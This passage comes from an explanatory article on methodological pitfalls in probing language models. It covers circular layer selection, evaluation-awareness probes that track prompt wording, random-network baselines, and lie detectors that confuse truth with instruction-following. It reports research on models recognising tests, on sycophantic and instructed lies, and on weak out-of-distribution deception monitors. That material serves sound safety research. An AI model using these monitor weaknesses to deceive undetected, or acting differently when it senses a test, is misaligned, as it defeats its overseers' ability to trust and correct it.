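The remaining problems are unrelated to circular selection. One is that a researcher has to write prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, and there are many ways to write them. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair surrounded the same task text, and the scoring prompts never changed.

On the four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between S and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs in the table use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch the session, and differ only in the deployment framing.

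| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations published in both earlier studies fall within this range. A researcher who uses only one wording could therefore report a positive or negative correlation in good faith, depending on the wording.

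The range is less surprising than it looks because it comes from only four models. If four scores are independent draws from a normal distribution and have no relation to size, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely. The correlations from thirty-six unrelated sets of four would then span roughly −0.95 to +0.95 on average. Noël similarly calculates that pure noise would often produce the same mixture of signs.

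A further test rules out noise from the choice of scoring prompts. Noël split those prompts into two halves 20 times and computed the slope of S against model size for each wording in each half. The slopes in the two halves correlated at 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set, so a given wording tends to produce the same trend on new prompts. The trend also varied with the wording in two other sets of models. Correlations between S and model size ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 for six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four sizes of OLMo-2. Positive trends were more common in both, at 67% and 83% of the wordings.

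Noël then asked how much of the variation in the scores comes from differences between models. This uses generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that treats each choice in a test as a possible source of variation. With k wordings and n blocks of scoring prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw reflects how much the ranking of models changes with the wording, σ²ₘᵢ reflects how much it changes with the scoring prompt, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that repeating the study with other wordings and prompts always gave the same ranking.

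In the four Qwen 2.5 models, differences between models made up 0.8% of the total variance, and a study with one wording had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a dependable comparison needs about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as they do in the published scores.

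The results across wordings also weaken the case for excluding Qwen. If small Qwen models score high because they saw the benchmark in training, they should do so under any wording. They outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wordings, so the odd pattern that Chaudhary and colleagues saw is weak evidence of contamination.

An earlier version of Noël's work advised researchers to leave out the first and last layers when taking the maximum. This choice was also circular, because Noël had picked the rule based on the results it gave. On wordings held back for testing, the rule's effect on reliability could have been anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the advice.

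### Word counts separate the classes

The benchmark's evaluation prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier using only the counts of 725 words, with five-fold cross-validation that kept repeated prompts in the same fold. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with an average of 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choices" and "would" predicted evaluation, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment.

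Nguyen and colleagues had checked for shortcuts of this kind. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so they concluded that their probe, at 0.816, had detected something more meaningful. The word-count result shows that those two baselines were too weak to support this conclusion. It would still be unfair to say that counting words beats the probe, because the word classifier was trained on the scoring labels and the probe's direction was not.

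Another of Manek's results fits this explanation. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score of all 11 models, 0.873, but when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation, it was right only 51% of the time. It also gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so trouble following instructions may partly explain its low accuracy.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. Another model then rewrote chat requests in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probes labeled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Probes trained on data with both formats in each class did so for only 7.2%.

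Devbunova takes the second result as a sign that a probe can learn context when format no longer reveals the answer. That is possible, but all the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead.

Format is a good clue that a test is under way, and a model might use it, but a probe that detects multiple-choice formatting doesn't show that the model has drawn any conclusion from the format. Any model that processes text will have different activations for a multiple-choice question and a request to write a message.

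### Limits of the reanalysis

Noël's main calculations use four models from one family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The main findings held in later runs on Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the figures varied widely. In OLMo-2, differences between models made up 13.1% of the variance, compared with 0.8% in the first family, and the reliability of a single wording was 0.263, compared with 0.018. A reliability of 0.263 is still poor, but it is different enough that the first family's figure should not be applied to others. Whether wording matters as much in the largest current models is unknown.

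Noël found that two of the released score files seem to have their rows and columns swapped. Reading the files as stored reproduces the published figure, but swapping them back changes the sign of the relationship with size. Noël has contacted both groups and takes no position on which version is right, so at least one of the published correlations is provisional.

Neither group appears to have published a reply. Singh and Chaudhary's paper came out a month after the reanalysis and doesn't cite it. They again pick layers by AUROC on the same benchmark, this time to decide where to intervene. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports the best layer's AUROC, which is above 0.7 in each of six models. On the benchmark that Noël examined, shuffled directions for the two Qwen models discussed above averaged between 0.65 and 0.72, so a score just above 0.7 is hard to interpret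 without a floor computed on the same data.

Neither Noël nor Devbunova claims that models lack a representation of being tested, and there is good behavioral evidence that large models can recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each model, the researchers chose the best set of up to five questions from a pool of 20, which allows more than 21,000 combinations, but they used only a fifth of the records to choose. On the held-out records, two of the models still scored 0.90 and 0.91.

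## Clean splits that still leave the claim in doubt

A probe can pass every check for circular analysis and still not support the conclusion researchers draw from it. For example, word counts nearly separated the two classes of the evaluation-awareness benchmark, and splitting its prompts differently would not have changed that. A clean test set shows how well a probe will do on more data from the same source, but not why the probe works or whether it will work on data from other sources.

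### A sentiment probe on an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a simple probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe's cross-validated accuracy was above chance, although the network had learned nothing from text. The title refers to the 2009 salmon scan, and part of the demonstration deliberately repeats that scan's uncorrected search, but the probe's accuracy can be explained without circularity.

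BERT starts by looking up a vector for each token. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but a given word always gets the same one. Let c_w be the share of a sentence's tokens that are word w, and E_w the vector for that word. Leaving aside word order and rescaling, the average activation at the first layer is h = Σ c_w E_w. A linear probe with weights v then gives the sentence the score

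v·h = Σ c_w (v·E_w).

The probe is a word-counting classifier that gives each word w the weight v·E_w. Training can find a v that gives "wonderful" a positive weight and "awful" a negative one, and because these words recur in held-out sentences, the probe works there too.

The random network loses little information about the words in a sentence. Reducing the word counts to 768 random combinations typically changes the squared distance between two sentences by only about 5%. Later layers mix the words, but each layer adds its output to what it receives, so much of the word information survives. Sentiment can be decoded from the random network, as it can from the sentences themselves, so the score is no evidence that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

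### Testing against randomised networks

A 50% baseline is therefore wrong for a claim about what a model has learned. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with copies that have the same architecture but random weights. They train the same kind of probe on each copy and compute a p-value as in a permutation test, but they randomise the network's weights instead of the labels. They used 20 randomised networks per task at first and 100 in a revised version. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass at the 5% level only by beating all of them. The table shows the results for three tasks, all with ten-fold cross-validation.

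| Task | Model | Weights randomised | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from their names | Pythia-160M | All except the token embeddings | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did reliably better than the random networks, though the later layers came closest. This doesn't prove that BERT learns nothing about sentiment, because averaging over a sentence favors word counts, which already work well on film reviews. The trained network might do better than the random ones on sentences such as "not nearly as awful as I expected".

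The test on place names is narrower. It keeps the trained token embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them, so it shows whether those layers add anything. A probe on the output of the random layers still predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.38, meaning that it accounted for about 38% of their variation. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did better, so those layers add some geographic information. But a researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would also credit them with much information that was already in the embeddings.

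Méloux and colleagues list other comparisons, including partly trained models, networks with a single randomised block, and random rotations of the activations. Rotations can test a claim about individual neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did with a random matrix, but not a claim that a concept is linearly decodable somewhere in the layer. A linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights is exactly as accurate after a rotation as before, because its weights can rotate too.

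### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Comparing a probe with one trained on a randomised network also can't show whether it reads the intended concept or something else the model learned. This is the main difficulty with lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, tests for this problem in several ways, using Llama 3.3 70B for its main results.

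They asked the model questions such as whether the Earth is round. The model answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther, an astrologer or a medieval physician. They kept 1,486 questions on which the assistant was right and the persona wrong. A false reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role.

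In this form the prompt gives the label away, because every true reply follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. They therefore made a second version in which both replies follow the persona prompt. They also built three test sets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood set, earlier turns reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
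- In the belief set, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, and the false answer agrees with that belief.
- In the compliance set, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11].

For most probes, the researchers chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data held out from the probe's own training set. This rule picked layers 4 and 5 for two probes devised by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The first was trained on identical facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The second was trained on one question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered with yes and no. In both cases the wording reveals the label in the validation examples as well as the training examples, which probably explains why such early layers did so well in validation.

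For their main results, von Klinski and colleagues instead used layers 22 and 36, where the two probes scored highest on a role-play dataset that Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023. The persona questions and the three other test sets are new, so no evaluation labels influenced the choice. The role-play data resemble the persona questions more than the probes' own training data do, and von Klinski and colleagues describe the exception as an advantage for these two probes. The table gives the AUROC for these probes and two others.

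| Probe | Personas, each reply under its own prompt | Personas, both replies under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty instructions, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Honesty instructions, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
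| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The later layers carried much stronger signals than the early ones, but those signals did not consistently indicate truth. With 200 examples in the belief set and 400 in the compliance set, an AUROC of 0.000 on the first or 0.170 on the second is about 12 standard deviations below chance, so these probes reliably ranked the answers in the wrong order.

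Reversing the second probe's direction again would not fix it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already reversed it once because that worked better on their data. Reversing it back would raise two of its scores, from 0.196 to 0.804 and from 0.000 to 1.000, but lower another from 0.956 to 0.044. Every other earlier probe scored below 0.4 on the compliance set, and the lowest scored 0.032. Models learn in training to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually go together, and a probe can learn one instead of the other.

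The second persona test uses replies the model didn't write itself, which might be enough to make the probes fail. To check this, the researchers placed both replies under the ordinary assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the persona prompt, so unnatural replies alone don't explain the failure.

Their own probe is trained on simple facts, plus questions that the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, which breaks the link between truth and compliance in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three special sets are unsurprising, since they designed it to pass them. Its persona scores are better evidence because its training data contained no personas, although the second persona test reverses two of the same confounds. Passing several such tests isn't proof either. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the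 "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three special sets but 0.171 when both persona replies followed the persona prompt, so some other confound must be affecting it.

A defender of the older probes could object to the definition of a lie. A model playing a flat-earther on request isn't trying to mislead anyone, so a deception detector might be right not to flag it. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because the user reads the same false statement whether or not the model means to mislead. The objection is weaker for the compliance set, where the model gives a wrong sum without playing a role.

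### Tuning on the data behind the headline

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* whether a model has one general direction for truth or separate directions for different kinds of truth. Their co-author Kriegeskorte was also the first author of the 2009 paper on circular analysis. The team collected true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), with about 1,200 examples of most kinds. They also built two sets of lies. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person.

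On Llama 3.3 70B, they chose the layer, type of probe, handling of tokens and penalty by how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on the others. They then reported five-fold cross-validation results on the same data. The finding that probes transfer well among the five kinds is therefore circular, because they used its test labels to choose the design. The bias is small, though. They compared roughly 100 settings, and even if these had independent errors, the search would add less than 0.01 to an average AUROC near 0.95.

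The other main result is that these probes almost entirely fail on the two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Neither set was used for tuning, so this result doesn't come from circular selection. It also doesn't seem to come from using a layer tuned for plain statements, because a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on both sets at the same layer.

Ying and colleagues conclude from this combined probe that general truth directions exist. Its high scores are sound evidence that one direction can separate true from false in every dataset it was trained on, but weaker evidence that the model has a general representation of truth. Suppose the model represents seven kinds of truth along seven perpendicular directions, which therefore have nothing in common. For each kind, the averages for true and false statements are six standard deviations apart along its direction. A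 probe that adds the seven directions together still separates each kind by 6/√7, or about 2.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.95 on all seven.

The paper raises this possibility, and an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B gives it some support. The experiment measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while pushing them along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are modest, and the questions were purely factual, which favors directions built from factual statements.

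Another of their findings depends on the penalty, although the choice of penalty didn't inflate any test score. They report that training a model to act as an assistant moves its representation of sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In two Llama models, probes trained on plain statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training, and 0.62 and 0.59 after it. But in the Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one chosen in the tuning.

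This study and the stress test also define lies differently. When a prompt instructs the model to answer falsely, von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer honest because it matches the model's default answer, while Ying and colleagues label it a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that classifies such an answer correctly under one definition will therefore be wrong under the other. Researchers have to choose a definition before they collect any data, since they can't resolve this difference with a split or control.

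### A control for each kind of doubt

Held-out data from the same source as the training data doesn't reveal a confound. Suppose another property agrees with the concept in 95% of a dataset's examples. A probe that reads only that property is 95% accurate on the training data and on any test data from the same source. If the property agrees with the concept in 5% of examples from another source, the probe's accuracy there is 5%. Collecting more test data from the first source only makes the estimate of 95% more precise.

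Shuffling the labels doesn't expose a confound, because it breaks their link with the confound as well as with the concept, so a confounded probe easily beats its permutation null. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a control classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the input. It also compares its probe with one trained on 64 random combinations of the activations, but warns that this is not a chance baseline because some of the original information survives the compression. Word information survives in a BERT with random weights for much the same reason.

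| Doubt about a good score | Matching control |
|---|---|
| The search fitted noise | Untouched data from the same source, with every choice made elsewhere |
| The probe reads something that accompanies the concept | A test set that separates the two, and the best classifier that uses surface features alone |
| The next dataset will be different | Whole datasets held out of training |
| An untrained network would do as well | The same probe on randomised networks |
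| The model doesn't use the information | An intervention on the activations |

The surface classifier should be as strong as the researcher can make it. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark in training, requires this and a control with random labels. *Structured but Silent* (2026) combines a surface classifier with a test set that has misleading wording. Its probe uses Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict which capabilities a query calls for, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. On 920 ordinary queries, the probe was correct 94% of the time, against 86% for the best text-only classifier. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60% and the best text-only classifier to 39%. Much of the probe's original accuracy seems to have depended on wording, but its lead grew from 8 points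 to 22, which is good evidence that it also uses information beyond the wording.

Sometimes the researcher has to add examples whose correct answer is "can't tell". In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that read diagrams, a probe was meant to predict the color of the node labeled A. It reached 100% accuracy on some parts of the image by predicting whatever color was there, regardless of which node it was. The researchers added diagrams without a node A and trained the probe to answer "not applicable" for them.

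Testing a probe under distribution shift requires holding out whole datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the 29th. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the datasets it hadn't seen, compared with 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation. The standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about one point across random folds. Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes, so under a random split a probe could often get the label right just by recognizing the dataset.

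Near-perfect scores within one dataset are common in research on deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits, not as the performance to expect on a new kind of deception.

Interventions need checking too. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject. An intervention on the subject's number should change all the information about that number (completeness) and leave other information alone (selectivity). They measured both with separate probes, trained on sentences in which the subject's number was unrelated to that of a nearby noun. No method was reliable at every layer, and methods that try to erase a property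 were far less reliable than methods that replace one value with another, such as singular with plural. If erasing a direction leaves the output unchanged, the model may still be using the concept through information that the erasure missed.

### When prediction may be enough

Someone who builds a monitoring tool can reply that much of this doesn't matter for their purpose. If the tool reliably flags false or dangerous outputs on the data it will be used on, its owner may not care whether the model represents the concept or uses it. Ying and colleagues similarly think their general direction could be useful for monitoring even if it can't steer the model. On this view, a hallucination detector that worked on a random network would still be a good detector, and a confound is acceptable as long as it holds wherever the tool is used.

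The reply is sound for tasks where labeled examples of the intended data exist, such as checking code from the same kinds of project for known types of flaw. A clean held-out score is then close to what the owner needs to know. Méloux and colleagues agree that explanations can be judged by their usefulness, but point out that a test of usefulness still needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. In the first persona test, for example, a filter that simply read the system prompt would have scored 1, so the scores above 0.9 that several probes achieved don't show that the probes are useful.

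The intended data are much harder to obtain for deception, because the lies that matter most may be unlike any that researchers have collected. Bajwa and Poesio got nearly perfect scores when they cross-validated a deception probe, but their five probes had AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722 on deception data from other sources. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The best of these probes would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag 999 honest responses.
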